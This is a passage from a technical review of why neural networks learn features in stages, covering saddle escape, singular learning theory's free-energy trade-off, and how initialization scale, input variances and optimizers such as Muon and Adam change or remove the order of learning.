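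The steps disappear because there are so many modes that their rises overlap. Near a singular value of 1, a mode takes about 2.2 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength. With $\rho=10^{-8}$, the next mode's rise comes at least that much later only if its singular value is about 0.24 smaller. If 100 modes shared the range from 0.5 to 2, neighbours would differ by only 0.015, and separating their rises would require $\rho$ to be around $10^{-127}$. In a network of fixed size, a small enough $\rho$ always produces separate steps. Martin and colleagues let the network grow first and shrink $\rho$ afterwards, so the steps merge and learning becomes continuous.

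Timing is self-averaging in this limit, meaning that for any fixed $\rho$ and time, the distribution of learned singular values converges to the same result for almost every random start. This happens because each mode starts from the combined weights of a number of neurons that grows with $d$, and $\rho$ doesn't shrink as $d$ grows. In contrast, when escape depends on a single overlap of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, escape time varies between runs even for large $d$. Simulations with 500 inputs, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the predicted distributions.

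The seed still affects the trained weights. If the network has more hidden neurons than there are modes, some of its starting weights remain in input directions that carry no signal. These directions depend on the seed, and the weights in them don't affect the outputs for the training data.

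## Degeneracy and the Bayesian account of stage order

Many changes to a wide network's weights, such as shuffling its neurons, don't affect its outputs. Researchers call this degeneracy. The theories discussed so far explain stage order mainly by how fast features grow during training, whereas the Bayesian explanation starts from how degenerate each solution is.

### Simple functions fill more of weight space

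A ReLU neuron with two inputs that are always positive outputs zero if both incoming weights are negative, whatever its outgoing weight is. This happens for a quarter of random initializations, so the zero function fills a quarter of weight space. Any other function fixes the product of the outgoing weight with each incoming weight, so the weight settings that produce it form only a curve, which has no volume.

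*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks in general behave like this. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that a function's probability under random weights falls exponentially as its description gets longer. If each extra bit halved the probability, a function that took 20 more bits to describe would be about a million times less likely. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds the same bias in untrained networks, so gradient descent can't be its only source. Belrose and colleagues also describe earlier work that estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would compute each function. These estimates correlated well with how often SGD found that function.

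Volume alone helps explain which function a network ends up with, but not why it would learn several in sequence. Learning them in sequence requires the advantage of simple functions to shrink relative to that of accurate ones.

### The free-energy formula

This happens in Watanabe's singular learning theory, the source of the earlier formula for a Bayesian learner's trade-off between fit and complexity. The posterior is the learner's belief after $n$ examples. The loss $L$ is now the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

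Each weight setting's share of the posterior is proportional to its initial share times $e^{-nL}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the setting's loss. If one setting's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, the ratio of its share to the other's falls by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 examples. Most of the posterior within any region therefore lies in settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the region's minimum.

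The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast the volume of such settings shrinks. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) explains, the volume $V(c)$ of settings within $c$ of the minimum loss scales as

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}.$$

More degenerate minima have a lower $\lambda$. If the loss near the minimum is $a^2+b^2$, then $\lambda=1$, and making $c$ a hundred times smaller makes the volume a hundred times smaller. If the loss is $a^2$, so that $b$ doesn't matter, then $\lambda=1/2$ and the volume shrinks only tenfold. If the loss is $a^4$, then $\lambda=1/4$ and the volume shrinks about threefold.

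In a regular model, where every parameter has its own effect, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) explains why this count fails for singular models, which include neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring a solution's complexity by the value of $\lambda$ around it. Researchers estimate this value from the average rise in loss at nearby weight settings.

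Setting $c=1/n$ gives a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, so a region's total share of belief is proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy, the cost in Watanabe's formula:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\ln n.$$

Suppose that a simple region has $L=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, and a complex one has $L=0.4$ and $\lambda=10$.

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Odds |
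|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2 | 86.1 | 450 billion to 1 for the simple region |
| 400 | 212.0 | 219.9 | 2,800 to 1 for the simple region |
| 497 | 260.9 | 260.9 | Even |
| 600 | 312.8 | 304.0 | 6,800 to 1 for the complex region |

The switch comes at about 500 examples and is sharp. Only about 55 more examples move the odds from 10 to 1 for the simple region to 10 to 1 against it.

In this comparison, a region is never favoured over one with both a lower loss and a lower $\lambda$. So as $n$ grows, the favoured regions go from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. Starting weights and batch order don't appear in the calculation. The architecture and the task determine $L$ and $\lambda$, and the only randomness is in which examples the learner receives.

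The learner can also skip a region. Suppose a third region has $L=0.35$ and $\lambda=12$. It overtakes the simple region at about 400 examples, before the middle region would at 497. The learner passes through a region only if moving to it reduces the loss more per unit of $\lambda$ than moving on from it does. Here, moving to the middle region reduces the loss by 0.0125 per unit, and moving from there to the third region reduces it by 0.025, so the learner goes straight to the third region.

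The short formula is an approximation for large $n$. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives a fuller version,

$$F_n = nL_n + \lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + \text{a random term},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the actual sample and $m$ is a second measure of degeneracy. The random term stays bounded as $n$ grows, and so does the contribution of the prior, the learner's initial belief. Both can still matter at moderate $n$. If they added 5 to the complex region's free energy, the crossover would move from 497 to about 556 examples.

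### Amount of data is not training time

The formula orders the stages by the number of examples, $n$, not by training time. If a Bayesian learner receives all 1,000 examples at once, it puts nearly all its belief in the complex region without ever favoring the simple one. Gradient descent on the same 1,000 examples could still pass through several stages, even though $n$ never changes. The number of training steps and the number of examples seen grow together only if training uses each example once.

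A posterior can also jump between distant regions, but a training run has to move between them in small steps. The formula applies around a local minimum, whereas in the saddle theories, plateaus occur at points where some nearby settings have a lower loss.

SGD approximates Bayesian learning if its noise is the same everywhere and in every direction, and the loss is not degenerate. Neural networks violate both conditions. Corlouer and colleagues cite work showing that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, can get stuck along a degenerate direction. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to connect SGD to Bayesian learning by modelling SGD as diffusion through a porous landscape whose structure depends on the learning coefficient. Its argument concerns SGD's behaviour over long training times, so it doesn't settle what determines the order of the early stages.

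### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of learning in one small network. The network passes six inputs through two hidden neurons and then has to reproduce them. Only one input is active at a time. The network has to store more features than it has hidden neurons, which is called superposition. Each input has two weights, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane.

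Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth. These are their values for three of the solutions:

| Solution | $\lambda$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon whose sixth output is a small constant | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

With these values, the short formula predicts that the switch from pentagon to hexagon happens at about 445 examples. Adding an estimate of the prior's effect, which the formula omits, moves the prediction to 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, the switch happened between 600 and 700 examples, so the Bayesian prediction was good only when it included the prior's effect.

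They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square. The plateaus in the loss matched solutions they had already classified, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose each time the loss dropped. But SGD never went from pentagon to hexagon, even though 1,000 examples are enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon.

One of the routes they recorded led instead from the ordinary pentagon to the version with a constant sixth output, which has the same $\lambda$ as the hexagon but a higher loss. By the paper's figures, a Bayesian learner with 1,000 examples would favour the hexagon over this version by about 50,000 to 1. The learner wouldn't favour this version even over the ordinary pentagon until it had about 1,600 examples.

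The route also varied between runs. Chen and colleagues plotted seven runs with transitions from a set of 30 seeds. All seven became more complex, but three went from a square to a pentagon, while the other four only moved between variants of the square.

Chen and colleagues concluded that a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training. They proposed a link in the other direction, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if SGD moves from one region to another, the second region also overtakes the first in posterior probability at some amount of data, even if a third region has a higher posterior probability than either. The observed transitions were consistent with this, except for two inconclusive cases at small $n$. This is a fairly weak test, because SGD lowers the loss anyway, so the hypothesis mainly requires $\lambda$ to rise at each transition.

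### Later tests

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested whether the formula could explain how a change in the data alters the stages. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. The rules came from a fixed set, so a network could memorize the set and work out which rule applied. It could also use ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule.

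Memorizing gives a lower loss, but its advantage shrinks as the set grows, and its complexity should increase. The formula then implies that networks should memorize small sets directly, pass through ridge regression on the way to memorizing medium ones, and stay with ridge regression for large ones. This matched the results:

- With the smallest sets, the networks went straight to memorizing.
- With 16 to 128 rules, they approached ridge regression first and then memorized.
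- With 362 rules or more, they were still using ridge regression when training ended.

Earlier researchers had already seen much of this pattern, so the new evidence is mostly the estimates of $\lambda$. For networks that memorized, $\lambda$ rose with the number of rules and passed the value for ridge regression around where the detour began, but it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules. The formula also implies that networks should always memorize eventually, and Carroll and colleagues could not establish why those trained on the largest sets of rules never switched to memorizing.

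Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to learning from rewards by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best possible one. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on a grid, where the cheese was often in the top-left corner. During training, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected any cheese on its way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 seeds, $\lambda$ averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in these stages.

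On average, the first transition adds 98 to $\lambda$ and the second adds 203, so we estimate that the middle stage should appear only if the second transition reduces regret by less than about 2.1 times as much as the first. The second transition reduces regret by more when the cheese is placed elsewhere more often. In two such settings, which also had the mildest penalty for long routes, every run skipped the middle stage. In another setting, only some of the 14 or 15 seeds skipped it. The short formula can't explain this difference between seeds.

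Complexity can also fall, as it gradually did during the mouse's last stage in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns a general solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats this as a competition between solutions with similar training loss, whose free energies differ by about $(\lambda_a-\lambda_b)\ln n$. The solution with the lower $\lambda$ is therefore favoured at every $n$. This can explain why the network eventually learns the general solution, but not why it memorizes first. Carroll and colleagues note that the omitted terms could account for such transitions.

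### How to tell it apart from saddle escape

The two accounts often predict the same order. One example is a linear network with ten whitened inputs, ten outputs, a noise variance of 1 in each output, and a target with singular values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For the Bayesian account, we can treat the best fit of each rank as a competing model. A 10×10 matrix of rank $r$ has $r(20-r)$ free parameters, and $\lambda$ is half that number, so it is 9.5, 18 and 25.5 for ranks one, two and three. Fitting each mode lowers the loss by half the square of its singular value.

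| Singular value | Relative escape time in a two-layer network | Examples at the Bayesian crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1,550 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 3,460 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 14,400 |

Both accounts predict that the strongest mode is learned first, so that order doesn't favour either. The spacing between stages is more informative, because the escape time from a saddle grows like $1/s$, while the number of examples needed in the Bayesian account grows roughly like $1/s^2$. A rise in $\lambda$ at each drop in the loss also does little to distinguish them, since networks that move between embedded saddles become more complex at each stage too.

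Varying the size of the starting weights gives a clearer test. If saddle escape controls the plateaus, smaller starting weights should lengthen them. In the Bayesian account, the starting weights could matter only through the prior, and the formula does not reproduce the escape laws. In Rawal and DeWeese's experiments, escape times followed those laws closely, which favours saddle escape on this test.

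We could also fix the number of training steps and vary the number of distinct examples. If saddle escape controls the stages, they should change little once the sample is large enough for accurate estimates of the signal strengths. If the Bayesian trade-off controls them, more examples should favour the complex solution, so a network might reach it with a large dataset but not a small one.

For some tasks, the short formula and the leap conjecture predict opposite orders. Let the target be $0.1x_1+0.3x_2x_3x_4$, with 1,000 inputs of $\pm1$ and a noise variance of 1. If $\lambda$ is 1 for the first term and 3 for the product, the short formula puts the product first, at about 400 examples compared with 1,460 for $x_1$. For one-pass SGD, the leap conjecture gives the same step counts as for the earlier target $x_1+x_2x_3x_4$, around 1,000 for $x_1$ and a million for the product. The product's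 coefficient is only three times as large, far too little to offset a roughly thousandfold difference in steps, so SGD should learn $x_1$ first on practically every seed.

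## Initialization scales, inputs and optimizers that change or remove the order

Most theories of stage order assume very small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs of equal strength, and plain gradient descent with small steps. Real training often violates all of these assumptions. Sometimes this only makes the stages blur together. In other cases, the network learns the features in a different order that is still the same on every run, or the order depends on the random seed.

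### Large starting weights

In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, the strength $w=ab$ of an aligned mode follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-w).$$

When $a$ and $b$ start small, $a^2+b^2$ grows along with $w$. If $a$ instead starts at 10 and $b$ at 0, the output still starts at zero, but $b$ only has to reach 0.3 to give the mode a strength of 3. Because $a^2+b^2$ stays within 0.2% of 100, $w$ approaches $s$ at a rate of about 100 whatever $s$ is. Modes with singular values 3, 2 and 1 all reach half their strength at time 0.0069, with no plateau.

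This is the lazy regime. To derive its general rule, let $e$ be the list of errors (target minus output) on the training examples, and let each row of the matrix $J$ contain the derivatives of one output with respect to all the weights. Gradient flow on half the squared error changes the weights at the rate $J^Te$, so the outputs change at the rate $JJ^Te$, and

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -Ke, \qquad K = JJ^T.$$

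$K$ is the tangent kernel. In the lazy regime it stays almost constant, so we can split the error along its eigenvectors. The component with eigenvalue $\kappa_i$ then follows

$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\,e^{-\kappa_i t}.$$

With eigenvalues of 3, 2 and 1, the error components halve at times 0.23, 0.35 and 0.69. The loss falls fastest at the start and then more and more slowly, without saddles or plateaus. The components are still learned in the same order on every run with the same kernel.

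The kernel depends on the inputs, the architecture and the starting weights, but not on the targets. The targets determine how much of each component there is to learn, but have no effect on how quickly its error shrinks. As a result, the lazy order can be the reverse of the small-initialization order. If the inputs have variance $\lambda$ along a mode, the last factor in the equation for $w$ becomes $s-\lambda w$. Here are the half-learned times for two such modes:

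| Mode | Singular value | Input variance | Both weights start at $10^{-6}$ | Weights start at 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.0069 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 13.1 | 0.0017 |

The small network learns A first because its singular value is larger, and the lazy network learns B first because its input variance is larger. Two researchers could therefore find opposite orders on the same data, each repeating perfectly, just because they chose different starting scales. (For wide linear networks, the variance threshold of Jacot and colleagues roughly separates the two cases.)

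In a network of finite width, the seed also affects the kernel. Suppose a lazy two-layer linear network has one output and two uncorrelated input directions whose variances differ by 10%. Each direction is learned at a rate equal to its variance times a sum of squared starting weights. If we ignore interference between the directions, the one with less variance is learned faster on about 38% of seeds with 10 hidden neurons, 16% with 100, and less than 0.1% with 1,000. If the variances are equal, the seed determines which direction is learned faster at any finite width. A finite network's kernel also changes slightly during training, in a way that depends on the targets, so some feature learning remains.

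### Inputs with unequal variances

Modes A and B evolve separately because the input-output correlation matrix and the input correlation matrix have the same directions. If their directions differ, the modes interact.

We can see this in the earlier example, where the target has weights 0.6 and 0.8 on two inputs and the first input has four times the variance of the second. The inputs' correlations with the target are 2.4 and 0.8. With a single output, these form one mode of strength $\sqrt{2.4^2+0.8^2}\approx2.53$, so the theory for whitened inputs would predict a single stage.

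Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, worked out what happens instead when one input direction has more variance than the rest. They proved that a two-layer linear network with small starting weights closely follows two equations. Let $w_1$ be its incoming weight along the correlation direction, $w_2$ its incoming weight in the perpendicular direction, and $a$ its outgoing weight, with $a^2=w_1^2+w_2^2$. In our example the equations are

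$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2.53\,a - (3.7\,w_1 - 0.9\,w_2)\,a^2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = (0.9\,w_1 - 1.3\,w_2)\,a^2.$$

The numbers 3.7 and 1.3 are the input variances along the two directions, and 0.9 measures the coupling between them. Near the origin, only $w_1$ gets a push proportional to the network's outgoing weight, and $w_2$ grows appreciably only after $w_1$ has become large. The second part of the solution therefore depends on the first, much as a later term in a staircase target depends on earlier ones.

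With a starting scale of $10^{-6}$, the first part starts growing rapidly at about time 5.4. If it finished before the second part began, the network's weights on the two inputs would be 0.65 and 0.22, and the squared error would have fallen from 2.08 to 0.35. The weight on the high-variance input would be slightly too large, and the other would be only about a quarter of its target value. The second part then reaches 95% of its final size in under 3 more units of time. Its speed depends mainly on the variance along its direction, and there is no second saddle to escape, so the error doesn't plateau again.

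The coupling disappears if all the variances are equal, or if the target lies entirely along the high-variance direction or entirely outside it. In a simulation with 30 inputs, Watanabe and colleagues gave one direction 21 times the variance of the others. The loss stayed on a plateau, dropped sharply, and then declined smoothly. The two phases were hard to tell apart when the difference in variance was small.

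The order should still repeat in this case, because the data determine both directions and the coupling. The seed mainly shifts the time of the first drop.

### Muon

Muon is an optimizer that has recently become popular for training large language models. Gradient descent updates a weight matrix by a multiple of the gradient, so the weights change fastest along the gradient's strongest directions. Muon keeps the gradient's singular directions but sets its nonzero singular values to approximately 1, so the weights change at about the same rate along each of those directions.

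Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, solved the equations for a simplified version without momentum, for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and aligned weights. Both weights of each mode grow at speed 1 until the mode is complete. Starting from nearly zero, its strength is

$$w(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

Modes with singular values 3, 2 and 1 therefore grow together and finish at times 1.73, 1.41 and 1. The weakest mode finishes first because it has the least distance to cover.

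The loss can be the same despite this difference. At time 1, every mode has strength 1, and the squared error is $2^2+1^2+0=5$. Gradient flow reaches the same error after its first stage, when it has learned only the strongest mode.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, also found that the modes finish from weakest to strongest. The weights in their study started small and random but aligned early in training. They support this with calculations and simulations but not a full proof.

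Once the weights are aligned, the seed barely affects the timing. Starting a mode's weights at $2\times10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-6}$ saves 0.000001 units of time, compared with $0.69/s$ under gradient flow. In this idealized model, even two modes whose strengths differ by 1% would finish in the same order on almost every seed.

In linear self-attention, simplified Muon trains all the heads together instead of one at a time. Dragutinović and colleagues found that, for long inputs and aligned weights, a head finishes learning a direction with variance $\lambda$ at a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. Heads learning directions with variances of 3, 2 and 1 therefore finish at relative times of 0.69, 0.79 and 1. The head for the highest-variance direction finishes first because it has the smallest final strength.

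They then tested full Muon on a nonlinear image classifier. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. With SGD, the network relied mainly on the digit for much of training. With Muon, it began using the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. Peak accuracy on images without the pixel was higher with SGD when the training pixel was dim, but higher with Muon when it was bright. This fits the idea that SGD favours whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns the two more evenly.

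In another task, a linear network had to connect each of seven input sources to each of seven outputs, with the same rule for every pair. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. With SGD, it learned one shared rule and also got the other pairs right. With simplified Muon, it learned the training pairs separately and failed on the rest. Under gradient descent, a shared solution grows faster because many pairs contribute to its gradient, and Muon removes this advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that which solution the network learns may then depend on other factors, such as the random starting weights. If so, the result could vary with the seed, but the experiment didn't test this because it compared optimizers rather than seeds.

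### Random batches can bring the order back

These equations for Muon use the exact gradient over all the data. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small batches can again make stronger modes grow faster than weaker ones.

For an aligned mode, simplified Muon uses only the sign of the remaining error. If two modes have errors of 0.3 and 0.1, both signs are $+1$ without noise, so both modes grow equally fast. Adding random noise with standard deviation 1 to each error before taking the sign often makes the sign negative, and the signs then average about 0.24 and 0.08. The ratio of these averages is close to the original 3 to 1, so the mode with the larger error grows about three times as fast.

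With strong noise and a suitable rescaling of time, the average growth of a mode in a two-layer network becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \sqrt{w}\,(s-w).$$

When training starts near zero, a mode's half-learned time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$. The table compares this case with the other two, scaling the strongest mode's time to 1 in each.

| Singular value | Gradient flow from $10^{-6}$ | Muon without noise | Muon with strong noise |
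|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 1.73 |

The noise restores the order but not the long plateaus. With $L$ layers, $\sqrt{w}$ becomes $w^{1-1/L}$. As $L$ grows, this approaches the growth law of gradient flow in a two-layer network, so the stages separate more clearly.

The derivation assumes independent noise of equal size in every direction, which real batches don't produce. In Jacobs and Burkholz's matrix experiments, small batches separated the modes more sharply than the equation predicts. The sequential pattern also appeared in their experiments with momentum.

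The tests on larger networks are less direct because they measure the trained weights, so they don't show that features were learned in a particular order. In a vision transformer and a language model with 162 million parameters, smaller batches led to weights with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions the weights use. But quadrupling the language model's batch size raised its total effective rank by only 0.6%.

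Small batches may not always be enough either. In the task with seven inputs and outputs, the network trained with simplified Muon did not learn the shared rule even with batches of 14 examples.

### Adam and SGD

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by its typical recent size. Without the averaging, it reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step. In a diagonal linear network, where each feature has its own pair of weights, sign descent gives the same growth law as simplified Muon, so we again expect the features to grow together. In a fully connected network, Adam acts on individual weights rather than singular directions, and its effect on the order is harder to predict.

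*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the features that ReLU networks end up with. In its task, one class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other class forms two clusters on the right, stacked vertically. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and also depends on vertical position.

They proved that, with a simplified loss and fixed outgoing weights of $+1$ or $-1$, gradient flow makes every neuron point horizontally, which gives a straight boundary. With sign descent, the neurons with positive outgoing weights turn diagonally up or down and the rest point left, so the boundary bends. Whether a neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns up or down depends on whether its incoming weights start out pointing up or down. The seed therefore decides which of these neurons turn up and which turn down, but in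 a wide network about half turn each way, so the boundary is nearly the same on every run.

This shows that the optimizer can change which features a network learns, but gives little evidence about their order. Achour and colleagues saw long plateaus near degenerate saddles when they trained with Adam, so Adam doesn't remove every plateau. Whether it preserves the order across seeds is still open.

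### Steps too large to settle

In a balanced two-layer linear network, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error of a nearly learned mode with singular value $s$ by about $1-2\eta s$. If $\eta$ is larger than $1/s$, this factor is below $-1$, so the error flips sign and grows. For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the limits on $\eta$ are 0.33, 0.5 and 1, so at $\eta=0.4$ only the strongest mode keeps oscillating.

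Such steps can leave the order unchanged. Near the origin, each step multiplies a mode's weights by $1+\eta s$. At $\eta=0.4$, the weights of the three modes take about 18, 24 and 41 steps to grow from $10^{-6}$ to 1, so the strongest mode is still learned first.

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, analysed deeper networks. (At the edge of stability, the largest curvature of the loss hovers around $2/\eta$, the most that gradient descent can tolerate without oscillating.) With $L$ layers, a mode starts to oscillate when $\eta$ exceeds

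$$\frac{2}{L\,s^{2-2/L}}.$$

For $s=3$, this limit falls from 0.33 with two layers to 0.15 with three. In a three-layer simulation, the loss first fell in jumps as training moved from one saddle to the next, then oscillated regularly. The oscillations stayed within the strongest modes, and the singular directions didn't rotate. Increasing the step size further made the oscillations chaotic.

Step sizes moderately above the limit also make the layers more balanced, whereas gradient flow would preserve any imbalance, so they can erase part of the starting weights' influence. But Ghosh and colleagues started their networks from simple, aligned weights, so these results don't show whether the order repeats across random seeds.

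Rhee and colleagues found that Muon doesn't diverge when its steps are large, because its updates have a fixed size. Instead, it oscillates around the solution until the learning rate falls. It can also get trapped near the origin. If the weights $a$ and $b$ start at $-0.01$ and $0.01$, a step of 0.02 swaps their signs, and the next step swaps them back. With smaller steps, both weights can reach the same sign and grow. With large steps, the starting signs can therefore determine whether a narrow network learns a mode at all.

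### How long the starting scale matters

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its starting weights. They trained image classifiers with initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5, using ten seeds per setting, and compared average test accuracies. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training data at every scale, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest.

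With Adam and Muon, the range was only 4.3 and 4.0 percentage points. Training with SGD for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed the range, but higher learning rates and smaller batches reduced it. Das and colleagues propose that SGD's forgetting depends on

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2,$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. We can compare this quantity with their results, assuming the same number of epochs and the same learning-rate schedule throughout:

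| Batch size | Learning rate | Relative value of the sum | Range in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

Settings with similar sums have similar ranges, even though their batch sizes and learning rates differ. The long run also fits this pattern, because 5,000 epochs would raise the sum only about 17-fold. Penalizing large weights speeds up forgetting further. A strong penalty combined with a learning rate of 0.01 reduced the range to 0.3 points at both batch sizes.

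The networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Larger starting weights therefore mainly make each training step change the weights' direction less, which isn't quite the same as starting a linear network further from the origin. The experiment also measured only final accuracy, which could be the same at every starting scale even if the order in which the networks learned features depended on the scale.

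The table below lists the predicted effects of each condition. Except where it mentions them, it assumes that no signals are nearly tied.

| Condition | Order | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Small start, whitened inputs, small steps | Strongest mode first | Separate plateaus, with some variation between seeds |
| Moderately larger start | Usually the same | Shorter waits and overlapping stages |
| Lazy regime, wide network | Largest kernel eigenvalue first | No plateaus and little variation between seeds |
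| Lazy regime, narrow network or tied eigenvalues | Partly or wholly up to the seed | No plateaus |
| Small start, unequal input variances, shared directions | Largest singular value first | Much the same, as variance mainly sets the final strength |
| Small start, unequal input variances, different directions, one output | Correlation direction first, then a correction | One plateau, then a smooth decline |
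| Muon without batch noise | Modes grow together, and the smallest final strength finishes first | No saddle plateaus, and almost no variation once aligned |
| Muon with strong batch noise | Strongest mode first | Small gaps in shallow networks, larger ones in deep networks |
| Adam | Unclear, but strength may matter less | Plateaus still possible |
| Steps above the stability limit | Strongest mode first in linear networks | The strongest modes keep oscillating |
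| Tanh neurons | No general prediction after the first escape | Known law for the first escape only |
| SGD with high learning rates, small batches or a penalty on large weights | Effect on order untested | Final accuracy depends less on the starting scale |

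## How well predicted orders hold in trained networks

Repeating a training run with new seeds shows whether the order of the stages repeats, but not why. A race between signals, a chain of prerequisites and a Bayesian trade-off can each produce the same order on every run. To test one of these explanations, we need an order it predicts before training starts, preferably one the others don't predict.

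### What a fair test needs

The predicted order has to come from something measured before training, such as the singular values of the data. If we call a feature "weak" because a first run learned it late, a second run that also learns it late shows only that the order repeats.

We should measure the order of learning from the network's outputs rather than from the loss curve, because runs with identical loss curves can learn features in different orders. We also need to use the same rule in every run for when a feature counts as learned, such as when it first reaches half its final strength.

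Order and timing need separate scores. For order, we can use the rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose four features start at $10^{-6}$ and grow at rates of 4, 2.1, 2 and 1. The escape law for a strict saddle gives the predicted times in this table, and the two runs are invented:

| Feature | Predicted time | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
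| A | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| B | 6.6 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| C | 6.9 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| D | 13.8 | 20.7 | 13.5 |
| Rank correlation with prediction | | 1 | 0.8 |

In run 1, the network learns the features in exactly the predicted order, but every stage takes 50% longer than predicted. Starting at $10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-6}$ would have this effect, so the delay isn't evidence against the predicted growth rates. In run 2, all the times are within about 5% of the predictions, but B and C have swapped. This isn't much of a failure either, because the theory predicts that features this close in strength will swap on some seeds.

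Four features learned in random order would match a predicted order by chance one time in 24. Training more networks on the same data doesn't strengthen the test much, because if they all learn the features in the same order, they still amount to one comparison with the prediction. A stronger test needs more features or more datasets. We can use more seeds to measure how reliably the order repeats, but 20 matching runs out of 20 are still compatible with swaps on up to about 14% of seeds (at 95% confidence).

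### Predicted steps in self-supervised learning

In self-supervised learning, a network trains without labels. One common method shows the network two altered versions of the same picture, such as two random crops, and trains it to give them similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the picture) while keeping the embeddings of different pictures varied. Simon, Knutins and colleagues solved a simplified version of this method for a linear model with one layer of weights in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023).

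Their prediction uses a matrix of the correlations between pixels in one version and pixels in the other. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern that the model can learn, and its eigenvalue $\gamma$ is the signal strength. From small, aligned weights, the pattern's strength $\lambda$ in the embeddings follows

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 8\gamma\,\lambda\,(1-\lambda).$$

This is another logistic curve. With eigenvalues of 3, 2 and 1 and a starting strength of $10^{-12}$, the model has learned half of each pattern at times 1.2, 1.7 and 3.5.

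These steps come from the loss rather than from depth, since a single layer trained on labels would learn all its modes at the same time. The loss compares one embedding with another, so the weights appear twice in each comparison, and a pattern grows in proportion to its current strength, as in a two-layer network.

The loss in this model is the sum of $(1-\lambda)^2$ over the embedding dimensions, so learning any pattern lowers it by exactly 1. With three dimensions, it falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 regardless of which patterns the model learns or in what order. The information about the order is therefore in the times of the steps, not their heights.

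The final embedding gives a second check. If ten patterns have positive eigenvalues and the embedding has three dimensions, any three of them would bring the loss to zero. The race predicts that the network learns the three strongest, because they fill the embedding before the others have grown. But Simon and colleagues also proved that these three give the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights, so a general preference for small weights would predict the same final embedding, though not the times of the steps.

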